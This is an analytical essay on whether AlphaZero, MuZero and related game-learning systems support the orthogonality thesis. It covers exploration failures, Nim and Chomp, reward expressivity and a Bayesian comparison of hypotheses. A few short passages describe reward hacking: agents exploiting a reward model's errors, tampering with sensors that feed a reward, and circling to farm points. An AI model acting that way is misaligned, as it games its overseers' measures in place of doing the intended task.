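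*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the first four games in the table as exploration problems, because a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first positive reward. Suppose reaching that reward takes 100 choices, and a random player chooses acceptably two-thirds of the time. The player would get all 100 right in about 1 of every 400,000 trillion attempts. MuZero made about 5 billion choices while training on each game, enough for at most 50 million attempts of that length.

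Search can't make up for this, because until MuZero finds a reward, it has only zeros to learn from, and its search has nothing to distinguish one line of play from another. The search therefore mostly follows the policy, which is then trained to copy the search. Starting the trained agent from positions that human players had reached made little difference. From there it averaged 57 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 25 for random play.

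Board games rarely cause this problem because even two random players sometimes produce a winner. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, add that competition in self-play keeps new strategies within reach of each player.

The method fails at Skiing for a different reason. The player races downhill through gates. According to Badia and colleagues, the only reward comes at the end, as a penalty that grows with the time taken, with five seconds added for each missed gate. The agent therefore has to learn that missing a gate early in the run slightly worsens the total it receives much later.

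MuZero's discount may have made this worse. If a run of t steps costs t points at the end, then with a discount of 0.997 its value at the start is

−t × 0.997ᵗ

The discounted total is about −111 for a run of 500 steps and about −50 for a run of 1,000 steps. Once a run lasts more than about 333 steps, or 22 seconds of play, going slower improves the total, so an agent that pursued this objective well would waste time.

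This would explain why MuZero scored so far below random play in Skiing, and why R2D2, which used the same discount, scored almost the same (−30,022). If this is right, MuZero may have learned its discounted training objective quite well despite its very low score.

### How later programs did better

Agent57, also from DeepMind, was the first program to beat the human tester in all 57 games. It has no tree search. During training it adds a second reward to the score:

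total reward = game reward + β × novelty reward

The novelty reward is high when the screen differs from those the agent saw earlier in the same game and in training as a whole. A single agent learns 32 policies that differ in β and the discount, and a separate procedure chooses among them based on their recent scores. At the highest discount, 0.9999, a slower ski run gives a lower discounted return until the run lasts about 10,000 steps, or 11 minutes.

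Exploration can also hurt performance. Agent57's predecessor, Never Give Up, did well in several games that need exploration, but played about as badly as a random policy in Surround, where R2D2 reached the best possible score. Badia and colleagues added Agent57's procedure for choosing policies partly because games need such different amounts of exploration.

In 2026 programs can learn these games, but only with difficulty. Mhammedi and Cohan report by far the best scores yet in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture of any method without special knowledge of the games. Their program sends out a group of random explorers. When some die, it replaces them with copies of the explorer with the most points or, if several are tied, the one in the least familiar situation. A second program then learns a policy from the successful routes. The method has to return to saved game states, which is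 easy in a simulator but often impractical for a physical robot.

Mhammedi and Cohan still call efficient exploration "a major unsolved problem". *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods that reward novelty score no points in Montezuma's Revenge. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) uses the game as a standard test of exploration.

### When one stone changes the winner

In ordinary Nim, players take turns removing one or more stones from a single heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Each heap's size can be written as a sum of different powers of two, so that 3 is 2 + 1, 5 is 4 + 1 and 6 is 4 + 2. With best play, the player to move loses if every power appears an even number of times across all the heaps, and otherwise wins. Mathematicians call this calculation the nim-sum.

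| Heaps | Fours | Twos | Ones | Player to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Loses |
| 3, 4, 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Wins |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Loses |

Taking one stone from the heap of 5 turns the first position into the second, and the player to move is now winning instead of losing. The only winning reply is to take one stone from the heap of 3, which leads to the third position.

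In Nim, seeing only some of the heaps doesn't help a player predict the result. If a player can see heaps of 3 and 5 but not a third heap of zero to seven stones, exactly one of the third heap's eight possible sizes makes the position a loss. The same is true for any other two visible heaps of up to seven stones. In chess, someone who sees half the board and counts an extra queen can make a better guess about who will win. Neural networks learn to use partial clues like this more easily than they learn a rule that depends on every heap.

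In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game began with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 stones. The six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available. Every finite impartial game in which the last player to move wins is mathematically equivalent to Nim. The study has since appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*, according to Queen Mary University of London.

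| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Positions whose winner the value network got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% |

The five-heap network's 90% accuracy is no better than always answering "win". Zhou and Riis tested the network on every position, and the player to move can win from exactly 90% of them. In the larger games, always answering "win" would be right in more than 92% of positions. Zhou and Riis compare the seven-heap result with random guessing, but if they sampled the positions evenly, the network did much worse than always answering "win".

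The program's choice of moves is clearer evidence of failure. With seven heaps, the policy picked a winning move hardly more often than a random policy. Three moves win from the starting position, and the search identified none of them after more than 4 million simulations. In a five-heap position with 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 stones, the only winning move takes seven stones from the last heap. The policy assigned a 97.4% probability to taking eight, and the search visited the winning move about nine times in more than 4 million simulations.

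This kind of failure is harder to notice than a score of zero. The program's rating against its earlier versions kept rising for much of the training, even with seven heaps, and its errors on its training targets fell. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who gets the best result from the normal starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in any position that can arise. A self-play rating doesn't reliably measure either ability if all the opponents share the same weaknesses.

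### Why Nim is hard for the network

Self-play causes part of the difficulty, because a winning position is recorded as a loss if the player later makes a mistake and loses the game. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) argues that such misleading results make parity (whether a count is odd or even) especially hard to learn. In chess and Go, search can often find the best move even if the network misjudges the position.

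Zhou and Riis illustrate this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They composed a chess endgame that works like Nim with heaps of 3 and 2. Leela's policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%, but its search found the winning move after examining only a few positions.

Zhou and Riis checked whether the network was the obstacle in Nim by replacing it with a table that stored a separate policy and value for each position. With five heaps, the table's policy was about twice as accurate as the network's, but its values were no better.

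Zhou and Riis also changed the rules so that each player could take stones only from their own heaps. The last player able to move still won, but the best strategy was now to take one stone at a time to outlast the opponent. The original program learned this within ten rounds of training. They conclude that the need to calculate parity caused the earlier trouble. The test is less decisive than it looks, because "always take one" is a very easy strategy for other reasons too.

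This second test kept the objective of making the last move and changed only the game's dynamics, and a hard game became easy. The difficulty of that objective therefore depends on the game.

Zhou and Riis do not claim that AlphaZero's method could never master Nim. They tried a limited range of networks, and the one they used treats the order of the heaps as meaningful, although the order makes no difference to the game. They also ran their simulations on eight ordinary processors, far less computing power than DeepMind used.

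### Chomp and Connect Four with an exact solver

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* compares AlphaZero's moves in Chomp and Connect Four with those of an exact solver. Chomp is another impartial game. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with every square below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Connect Four is not impartial, because each player drops discs of their own colour into columns and tries to line up four.

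On square Chomp boards, AlphaZero played perfectly in the sample games. It took the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which left one row and one column of equal length, and then matched each of its opponent's moves in one with the same move in the other. This strategy doesn't work on 9×10 or 10×11 boards, where AlphaZero made mistakes in every game.

The study tried two remedies. One gave the network the last three positions instead of only the current one. The other used the solver during training, by adding a term to the loss:

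loss = policy loss + value loss + λ × solver loss

The solver loss is large when the policy gives a low probability to the solver's best moves, and λ sets its weight. The percentages below cover moves in 60 games of self-play, and the last column covers positions reached by random moves. For Chomp, both sets exclude positions that are already lost.

| Game | Training | Moves that matched the solver | Games without a mistake | Matches in random positions |
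|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | Ordinary | 60.9% | 0 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | Three positions | 48.3% | 0 | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | Solver loss | 94.8% | 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Ordinary | 47.4% | 0 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Three positions | 46.3% | 0 | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Solver loss | 100% | 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Ordinary | 78.5% | 0 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | Solver loss | 84.9% | 0 | 43 of 56 |

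The solver loss greatly improved play in Chomp, so the same kind of network could represent much better play than it had found through self-play. On these boards, poor training targets seem to have been a larger obstacle than the network itself. The network trained on the 10×11 board played perfectly in its own games but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions, so it may have learned particular lines of play more than a general rule.

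The solver loss requires a program that has already solved the game, so it does not show that AlphaZero can learn these objectives unaided. Each Chomp network also trained on only 7,000 games of self-play, and each Connect Four network on 14,000, far fewer than AlphaZero played to learn chess. Longer training might remove many of the mistakes, particularly in Connect Four.

### Partners instead of opponents

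Self-play can also fail when players share an objective. Hanabi, the usual test case, is a card game in which players try to build a shared set of cards in order. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and players can give each other only a limited number of hints.

Suppose a player must either play or discard a card, and only their partner knows which is right. The partner can mention the card's colour or its number. One pair of agents might learn that a colour means "play" and a number means "discard", while another pair learns the reverse. Both pairs succeed every time, but if they swap partners, every choice is wrong. A player who ignored the hints and guessed would be right half the time.

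Agents trained by self-play in Hanabi can therefore score very well with the partner they trained with and badly with an agent from another training run, and this would not show in their training scores.

This problem takes a different form in chess and Go. Players don't need to agree on a convention with their opponents, because in a two-player game with opposed interests, a perfect strategy guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does. An imperfect player can still have weaknesses that its training opponents never exploited.

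Hanabi, a cooperative game with hidden information, is not a direct test of AlphaZero or MuZero. AlphaZero's search assumes that the players are opponents, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information. The problem also comes partly from the choice of objective. Self-play rewards an agent for scoring well with a copy of itself, so anyone who wants an agent to cooperate with strangers has to train it with a variety of partners.

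### Can another method reach the same objective?

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply that these objectives are just difficult, which the thesis allows. That reply could excuse any failure, but one way to test it is to see whether another method achieves the same objective. If one does, the failure is better evidence of a limit in the first method than of a problem with the goal.

Agent57 beat the human tester in all six Atari games where MuZero failed, so highly capable agents with these objectives can exist. Rewarding the score alone was not enough for MuZero, and Agent57 also needed a reward for novelty during training.

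A program of a few lines can play Nim perfectly by calculating the nim-sum. An agent built to win at Nim can therefore be very simple, as the strong form of the thesis requires. But the program's skill comes from a person who already knew the formula, so it provides little evidence about whether a general learner could acquire the objective.

A method that fails to learn an objective can partly succeed if it has better information. *NIM*, an interactive web page, compares a network that sees only the current position with one that also sees the previous position. The first stays near chance, while the second can learn to undo the opponent's change. If the heaps were 3, 5 and 6 and the opponent reduced the 5 to 4, only the count of ones changed, so the player restores it by reducing the 3 to 2. This works only if the previous position was balanced, and the extra positions did not help in the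 game Chomp.

The exact solver plays Chomp perfectly on the boards in the study, but it becomes too slow on larger boards. Success is harder to define for cooperation with strangers, because it depends on who the strangers are.

These cases refute the claim that AlphaZero's method can learn any objective equally well. They also count against statistical independence between capability and goals, at least among agents trained this way. MuZero's human-normalised scores ranged from −101% to 28,487%, so how capable an agent became depended heavily on the game whose score it was trained to maximise, though the games also differ in their dynamics. None of these cases is strong evidence against the claim that a capable agent could have almost any goal.

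### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no search method is better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible objective. For example, three boxes that each contain either 0 or 1 point can be filled in eight ways. Whichever box a player opens first, it contains a point in four of the eight arrangements. Whether or not the player finds a point, four arrangements remain possible, and the second box contains a point in two of them. Opening one box therefore gives no information about the next, so no order of opening them is better on average.

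A method that does unusually well on some objectives must do worse on others, so no learner, including AlphaZero, can beat every rival on every conceivable objective.

But the average gives equal weight to every objective, the overwhelming majority of which have no pattern. With 100 boxes, fewer than one arrangement in a billion can be described in fewer than 70 binary digits. The goals that people discuss, such as checkmate or making paperclips, have much more structure than a random list of points, so a method can do better than its rivals on nearly all such goals without contradicting the theorems.

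The theorems don't explain the failures in these games either. AlphaZero's method struggled with Nim even though Nim, unlike a patternless objective, has a short, exact rule. The theorems also don't limit which goals an intelligent agent could have. They are about how quickly different methods find good options, and a player who opens all three boxes will find every point in any of the eight arrangements.

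## How wide a range of objectives has been tried

Nim and Chomp were hard for AlphaZero's method to learn, but as objectives they are much like chess and Go. In all four games, two opposing players can see the whole position, chance plays no part, the game must end, and a short program can determine who won. Most goals that people care about lack several of these features. Researchers have applied AlphaZero, MuZero and related methods to problems that lack some of them.

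### What each property does for learning

| Property of AlphaZero's games | How it helps | MuZero in Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | Self-play supplies an opponent of matching strength | Plays alone |
| Opposed interests | One estimate serves both players, with its sign reversed | Does not apply |
| Full information | The best move depends only on the position | Mostly holds, since recent screens show what matters |
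| Known rules | The search sees exactly where each move leads | Learns its own model |
| Definite end | Every game produces a result to learn from | Learns from points scored along the way |
| Computable result | Nobody has to judge the games | The game keeps the score |

A player learns most from an opponent of equal strength, because either side could win. In 100 games against an equal, it has about 50 losses to learn from. If one player is much stronger, 99 of the 100 games might end the same way. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games stay close from the first random moves to superhuman play.

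Full information matters because it gives every position a best move. In rock-paper-scissors, where players lack full information, no single choice is best, because rock is right against an opponent who favours scissors but wrong against one who favours paper. A program that learned by finding the best reply to its own latest policy could cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors. The safe strategy is to choose each at random a third of the time, and a search for one best move is poorly suited to finding it.

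Training on a huge scale is possible because a program can compute the result of each game. If a person had needed one minute to judge each of AlphaZero's 44 million practice games of chess, the judging would have taken about 84 years without a break.

### Video compression and an opponent made from the past

Streaming services compress videos to save bandwidth. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) trained MuZero to decide how finely an encoder stores each frame. Finer storage gives a better picture but uses more bits, and the whole clip should stay within a size limit. An encoder that uses too many bits on a still opening scene will have few left for fast action at the end.

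This problem has no opponent, so the researchers had the agent compete against its own past results. For each clip and size limit, they kept running averages of the picture quality the agent had achieved and of how far it had exceeded the limit. Each new attempt received +1 or −1 depending on how it compared with those averages, with staying within the limit taking priority over picture quality.

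| Average so far | New attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | Within the limit, better picture | +1 |
| Within the limit | Within the limit, worse picture | −1 |
| Within the limit | Over the limit | −1 |
| Over the limit | Over by less | +1, whatever the picture |

The average the agent had to beat improved along with the agent. Mandhane and colleagues had also tried the more usual approach of penalizing the agent for going over the limit. No single penalty suited every clip, and MuZero did not reach a reasonable solution that way. They got good results only after making the objective much like winning and losing.

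On 3,062 five-second clips, the agent needed 4.72% fewer bits on average than the encoder's standard control program for the same picture quality. It went over the bit limit in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard program. A second agent, which was also rewarded for saving bits when it could not improve the picture, needed 6.28% fewer. As expected from this small change of goal, the second agent came within 5% of the limit less often than the first (70% of cases against 84%).

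The reward measured picture quality with PSNR, which compares the pixels of the original and compressed videos. When Mandhane and colleagues measured quality with VMAF instead, which is meant to reflect how people perceive it, the first agent's saving fell to 0.53%. MuZero had improved much more at the objective it was given than at what a viewer would want.

### Matrix multiplication with two different rewards

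AlphaTensor, which DeepMind built on AlphaZero, searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The standard method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven, and applying it recursively multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

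Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game. The player starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the matrix multiplication problem, and each move subtracts a simple pattern from it. Each pattern corresponds to one multiplication, so a player who reduces the array to zeros in 47 moves has found a correct method with 47 multiplications. The player loses one point per move.

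AlphaTensor found a 47-step method for multiplying 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. According to Fawzi and colleagues, this was the first improvement on Strassen's 49-step method for that case in about 50 years. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix in 76 steps, down from the previous best of 80.

The researchers then changed the reward and kept the game the same:

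new reward = old reward − λ × running time

The running time is how long a finished method takes on a particular chip, and λ sets how much it counts. With this reward, AlphaTensor found methods that ran faster than Strassen's on a graphics processor and on one of Google's own chips. These methods used more additions than Strassen's, and those tuned for one chip did less well on the other. This is one of the cleaner changes of goal in the AlphaZero research, because the moves stayed the same, the solutions changed, and success could be measured by timing. The change was still moderate, since the old reward remained part of the new one.

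AlphaTensor also needed more than a change of reward. It has a specially designed network, and it learned partly from 5 million solved examples that the researchers generated by working backwards from the answer. Its search uses an optimistic estimate of each position instead of the average, because a mathematician needs only one excellent solution, whereas a chess player has to do well game after game.

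### Physics, sorting and proofs

Other one-player applications follow the same pattern. In 2020, physicists at Aarhus University used AlphaZero to choose sequences of control pulses for quantum systems. A simulation scored each sequence by how closely its result matched the intended operation.

DeepMind's AlphaDev, from 2023, writes short sorting programs one machine instruction at a time. Its reward depends on whether the program sorts test lists correctly and on how short or fast the program is. Its program for sorting three items used 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human program, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted some of its code.

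AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, so they still did part of the work of making the objective checkable.

Guei and colleagues also mention versions of MuZero for physics simulations and for environments that involve chance. The method therefore does not need known rules, a second player or a deterministic environment, at least when researchers adapt it.

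### Games with hidden information

AlphaZero is harder to adapt to poker and Stratego because each player knows things the other does not. The value of a bet in poker depends on what the opponent will infer from it, which depends on how often the player bluffs. A search therefore has to cover every hand each player might hold and what that player would do with it.

Student of Games, another DeepMind program, uses a search designed for games with hidden information. The same algorithm learned chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. It beat the strongest openly available poker program and a leading Scotland Yard program, but it was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go.

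DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego, in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces, and reached the level of expert humans in 2022. It learned by self-play and used no search, so its success is evidence about self-play but provides little evidence about whether AlphaZero's combination of search and learning would work in the same game.

In both cases, the designers adapted the method to the information available to players but kept the same kind of objective. The players are still trained to beat each other, and the rules still determine the winner.

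### Language models that learn by playing

Some researchers now use games to train large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. The model plays both sides of a game described in text, and the result of the game is its reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *GAMESMITH* that earlier projects of this kind used one to six games written by hand. The team had a language model invent 26 more and added three from an earlier project called SPIRAL, for a total of 29 families of games.

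The games are of three types: placing marks on a grid, betting with hidden cards, and negotiating over resources whose value to each player is private. Li and colleagues produced 336 variants by changing the rules, size and text description of each game. Some of the rule changes affect who wins, so some variants may swap the goal. But the main results combine all the variants and do not isolate the effect of changing an objective.

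The model first learned to imitate a larger model's play and then improved by playing against itself. On 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning, the main model's average score rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after imitation and to 64.9% after self-play. Imitation therefore produced almost nine-tenths of the gain. In three other models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

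The experiment differs greatly from AlphaZero, since it uses no tree search and starts with a network already trained on a vast amount of text. Winning was also a means of improving reasoning, and the researchers rewarded it because a computer can check who won.

The language model that invented the games could write the rules of play but could not change the code that assigned rewards. A second model then wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers discarded any game whose two versions gave different results. Even the negotiation games end in a win for one side or a draw. Real negotiators can often reach a deal that benefits both sides, but the reward in these games counts one side's gain as the other's loss.

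### The property that remained

| Program | Objective | What it does without | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero for video | Best picture within a size limit | An opponent | A formula and the agent's own record |
| AlphaTensor | Few multiplications, or a short running time as well | An opponent | A count of moves and a clock |
| AlphaZero for quantum control | An accurate operation | An opponent | A simulation |
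| AlphaDev | Correct sorting in few instructions or little time | An opponent | Test lists, and a count or measured time |
| AlphaProof | A valid proof | An opponent in the usual sense | A proof checker |
| Student of Games | Winning | Full information, in two of its four games | The rules |
| DeepNash | Winning | Full information, and tree search | The rules |
| GameSmith | Winning | Full information in some games, and tree search | Fixed code |

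The only properties in the first table that all of these programs share are an automatic scorer and a definite end. They all have a scorer partly because of selection, since people are more likely to use a method that learns from millions of attempts when they can score those attempts easily. These successes therefore provide no evidence about whether learning would work without an automatic scorer.

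The scorers also differ in how closely they match what people want. A proof checker and the rules of Stratego define success exactly, while a formula for picture quality only approximates it, as seen in the much smaller saving when quality is measured with VMAF.

### What a reward can express

These programs also need their objectives expressed as numbers. Many researchers assume this is no real restriction. According to the reward hypothesis, all goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Reward 2022* (2022), a set of slides, attributes this hypothesis to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman.

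Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this idea for Markov rewards, the most common type. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action, and perhaps the next state. It cannot depend on anything that happened earlier unless the state records it. The researchers considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of events, and proved that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can express.

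One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. In a version of it, an agent passes through two rooms and presses a red or a green button in each. Its task is to press a different colour in each room, in either order. Let a and b be the rewards for red and green in the first room, and c and d the rewards for red and green in the second.

| First room | Second room | Total reward | Acceptable |
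|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | a + c | No |
| Red | Green | a + d | Yes |
| Green | Red | b + c | Yes |
| Green | Green | b + d | No |

The totals of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals of the two unacceptable ones. So the two acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting doesn't change this, since it only shrinks c and d.

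The task becomes easy to express if the second room's state records which button the agent pressed in the first room, because the designer can then give one point for pressing the other colour. But such records can grow quickly. A task that depended on the full sequence of presses in 20 rooms could require the agent to distinguish more than a million histories.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting, they found some sets that no reward could express. They also gave an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They showed that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them, which matters when designers are unsure where an agent will operate.

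*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal* (2024) notes that these proofs rely on a counterexample for each type of task. For three classes of tasks, including those with several objectives and those in which risk matters, it works out the exact conditions under which a Markov reward is enough.

The limit applies less strictly to AlphaZero, because the rules can score a finished game from the whole record of moves, as they do for chess draws by repetition. AlphaZero could therefore in principle learn the two-button task if its network also received the relevant history. The reward in the video experiment also went beyond the standard form, because it depended on how well the agent had done in earlier attempts at the same clip.

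### "Reward is enough"

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) are much more optimistic about reward. In *Reward is enough*, they propose that intelligence and all the abilities that go with it can arise from maximising a reward in a sufficiently rich environment. David Silver, the lead author, also led the work on AlphaZero.

"Reward is enough" describes a hypothetical agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, the agent might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and perhaps found a company. A squirrel that seeks food or a robot that keeps a kitchen clean would also need perception, memory and planning. The paper concludes that the ability to produce intelligence "may often be orthogonal to the goal that it is given".

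This claim comes close to the orthogonality thesis, and the pebble collector resembles Bostrom's sand-counter, but the essay offers the claim as a conjecture. Its evidence includes AlphaZero and agents trained on Atari, which it acknowledges are far narrower than anything in nature. The pebble argument predicts that different goals will lead to similar abilities once the environment is rich enough. AlphaZero learned different abilities in chess and in Go, but board games are too simple to test that prediction.

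The essay and the impossibility proofs are compatible. Silver and colleagues separate their hypothesis from the claim that rewards can represent every goal. They argue that pursuing one suitable reward would be enough to produce intelligence, which could be true even if many other goals could not be expressed as rewards. Their definition of the environment also lets its signals depend on everything that has happened so far, so a designer could reward the two-button task directly.

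Their definition still requires everything that matters about a goal to be combined into one number. A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, considers vector rewards, which keep several scores separate instead of adding them together. The designers of the video agent faced this problem on a small scale when they could not find one weighting of picture quality against file size that worked for every clip.

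### Goals that nobody has tried in these experiments

No experiment described here gave AlphaZero or MuZero an objective that a program could not score, such as writing a moving poem or explaining a theorem clearly. Silver and colleagues suggest that people could supply the reward for such vague goals by rating what the agent does. Developers of language models use human ratings, often by training a second network to predict them. That network can then score the agent automatically, but the agent may learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

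The experiments also include almost no goals about the wider world. In chess, the position in the computer's memory is the real position, so the program cannot be wrong about whether it has given checkmate. An agent meant to count the sand on Boracay would have to rely on cameras or other instruments, and a reward based on their readings might be easier to increase by tampering with them than by counting sand. AlphaTensor's running-time goal comes closest, because running time is a physical fact about a real chip. But AlphaTensor could affect it only by proposing a different way to multiply matrices.

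Also missing are goals about the agent itself, such as reasoning without bias, becoming less intelligent, or keeping its present values when someone tries to change them. AlphaZero's input describes a board and its only actions are legal moves, so it cannot examine or alter its own network. Bostrom and Armstrong both make exceptions to their theses for certain goals of this type, and experiments with games cannot test whether those exceptions are the right ones.

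Finally, none of the objectives requires the agent to understand a moral concept. Tampuu and colleagues got two Pong players to cooperate, but the reward was a count of missed balls. In the negotiation games that language models play, an agent that makes a fair deal is rewarded only if it also wins. A programmer could reward an equal division of the resources, and an agent could probably learn to produce one. But the programmer would have decided that fairness means equal shares, and the agent would only have to count. An agent whose goal was to be fair would also have to recognise when equal shares were unfair, for example because one side had done all the work.

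## How far the results support the independence of intelligence and goals

It is hard to find anyone who has defended at length the step from game programs to the orthogonality thesis, though it is easy to make in conversation. Writers on AI risk usually mention game programs to make some other point. *The Problem*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of its case for AI risk, uses AlphaGo Zero to show how quickly a program can overtake people, and the chess program Stockfish to illustrate the relentless pursuit of a single end. Armstrong repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry, which captures the intuition well but isn't an argument.

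The philosopher Leonard Dung comes closest to giving one in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. He points out that most leading AI systems learn at least partly from rewards that people specify, and argues that people can train such a system to become excellent at maximising more or less any reward, even one as simple as a video game score. As further evidence, he cites agents that exploit a badly designed reward even when it is pointless, for example by moving in circles for ever to collect points.

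Dung says this argument holds only if the reward is not too sparse, which is consistent with MuZero's failure in Montezuma's Revenge, and that it may not apply to systems that learn without rewards. He also leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could train the broad real-world abilities of a superintelligence. If only a few rewards could, those abilities would restrict an agent's goals.

### The argument in premises

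The following is a reconstruction of how the argument might apply to AlphaZero and MuZero. Dung does not base his argument on these two programs.

1. AlphaZero and MuZero became superhuman at pursuing many objectives, including checkmate, territory in Go and the scores of dozens of Atari games.
2. Much the same learning method produced all of these agents.
3. An agent trained on an objective has that objective as its goal.
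4. Skill at pursuing an objective in a game is the kind of intelligence that the thesis is about.
5. What is true of these objectives and agents is also true of other goals and of far more intelligent agents.
6. Therefore, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

The experiments support the first two premises, with some corrections. MuZero failed at six Atari games, people adjusted the settings for different games, and most of the experiments changed the dynamics along with the objective. No experiment with these programs tests the next three premises, and the conclusion depends on all three.

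The fifth premise requires the most evidence, and the games DeepMind tested were not a random sample of all possible goals. There were 60 of them, if the three board games and the 57 Atari games count equally. People invented them for other people to play, and a computer could score every one. If DeepMind had instead drawn 60 goals at random and the method had learned them all, we could be fairly confident that it would fail on fewer than about 5% of the rest, because a method with a 5% failure rate would have only a 4.6% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row.

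### What follows under each reading

| Reading of the thesis | What the results contribute | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Agents that are very skilled within a game can have each of the objectives that training taught them | Strong for those objectives, weak for others |
| No extra cost | A change to the scoring code can be tiny, but some objectives took far more training or failed | Mixed |
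| Statistical independence | Researchers chose every objective | None |
| Exchange | Networks trained on ordinary Hex lost every game of misère Hex, and the reverse | Against it, for networks without preparation or retraining |

If the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, one successful agent is enough to show that a goal is compatible with skill. Armstrong distinguishes two ways to deny the thesis. "Incompleteness" says that no superintelligence designed by people could have certain goals, and "convergence" says that all such machines would end up with one of a few goals. Each success in a game shows that one more goal is within reach, but nobody had suggested that checkmate wasn't. The dispute is about pointless or cruel goals in a machine that understands why people object to them.

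Yudkowsky uses the thesis to support two practical claims: that people can build a benevolent AI, and that if they make a mistake, the AI will not decide to be benevolent anyway. AlphaZero supports the second claim only a little, because although chess training never made it pursue anything except better chess, it had no means of pursuing anything else.

It is hard to judge from these experiments whether a goal adds difficulty of its own, because they measure the difficulty of the objective and the game together. AlphaZero took much longer to learn Go than chess, but Go also has a larger board and longer games. The cleaner comparisons are also inconclusive. The Go program that trained on its margin of victory played badly, but possibly because its search settings suited a different reward.

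The results provide no evidence about whether intelligence and goals are statistically independent. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several ways the two could be correlated in practice. For example, a machine might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. No such effect could appear in a program that only plays chess.

A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* describes another claim that people often draw from the thesis, that a simple AI starts with a silly goal, becomes vastly more intelligent and keeps the goal. AlphaZero doesn't demonstrate this, even though it went from random to superhuman play with the same objective. The objective was written in the training code, which the program could not change, so the result doesn't show what an agent would do if it could revise its own goal.

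### Weighing three hypotheses

A calculation using Bayes' rule shows which rival views the results can distinguish between. The rule multiplies the probability a person gave each hypothesis before seeing the results (the prior) by the probability of the results if that hypothesis were true (the likelihood). Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives that hypothesis's new probability (the posterior). The numbers below are illustrative.

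| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: intelligence and goals are independent in all agents | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| H2: they are independent in game players, but general reasoners converge on similar goals | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| H3: each objective needs its own kind of intelligence | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The probability of H1 rises from 0.4 to 0.49, so the AlphaZero and MuZero results do make independence more likely. But the probability of convergence among general reasoners rises by the same amount, and both rise only because the probability of H3 falls.

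The results do not change the relative probability of independence (H1) and convergence (H2), whatever the priors. Someone who began with 0.1 for H1 and 0.7 for H2 would end with about 0.12 and 0.85, and would still consider convergence seven times as likely as independence. More games would not change the ratio either. If a thousand further successes eliminated H3, someone who started with equal priors for H1 and H2 would end with 0.5 for each.

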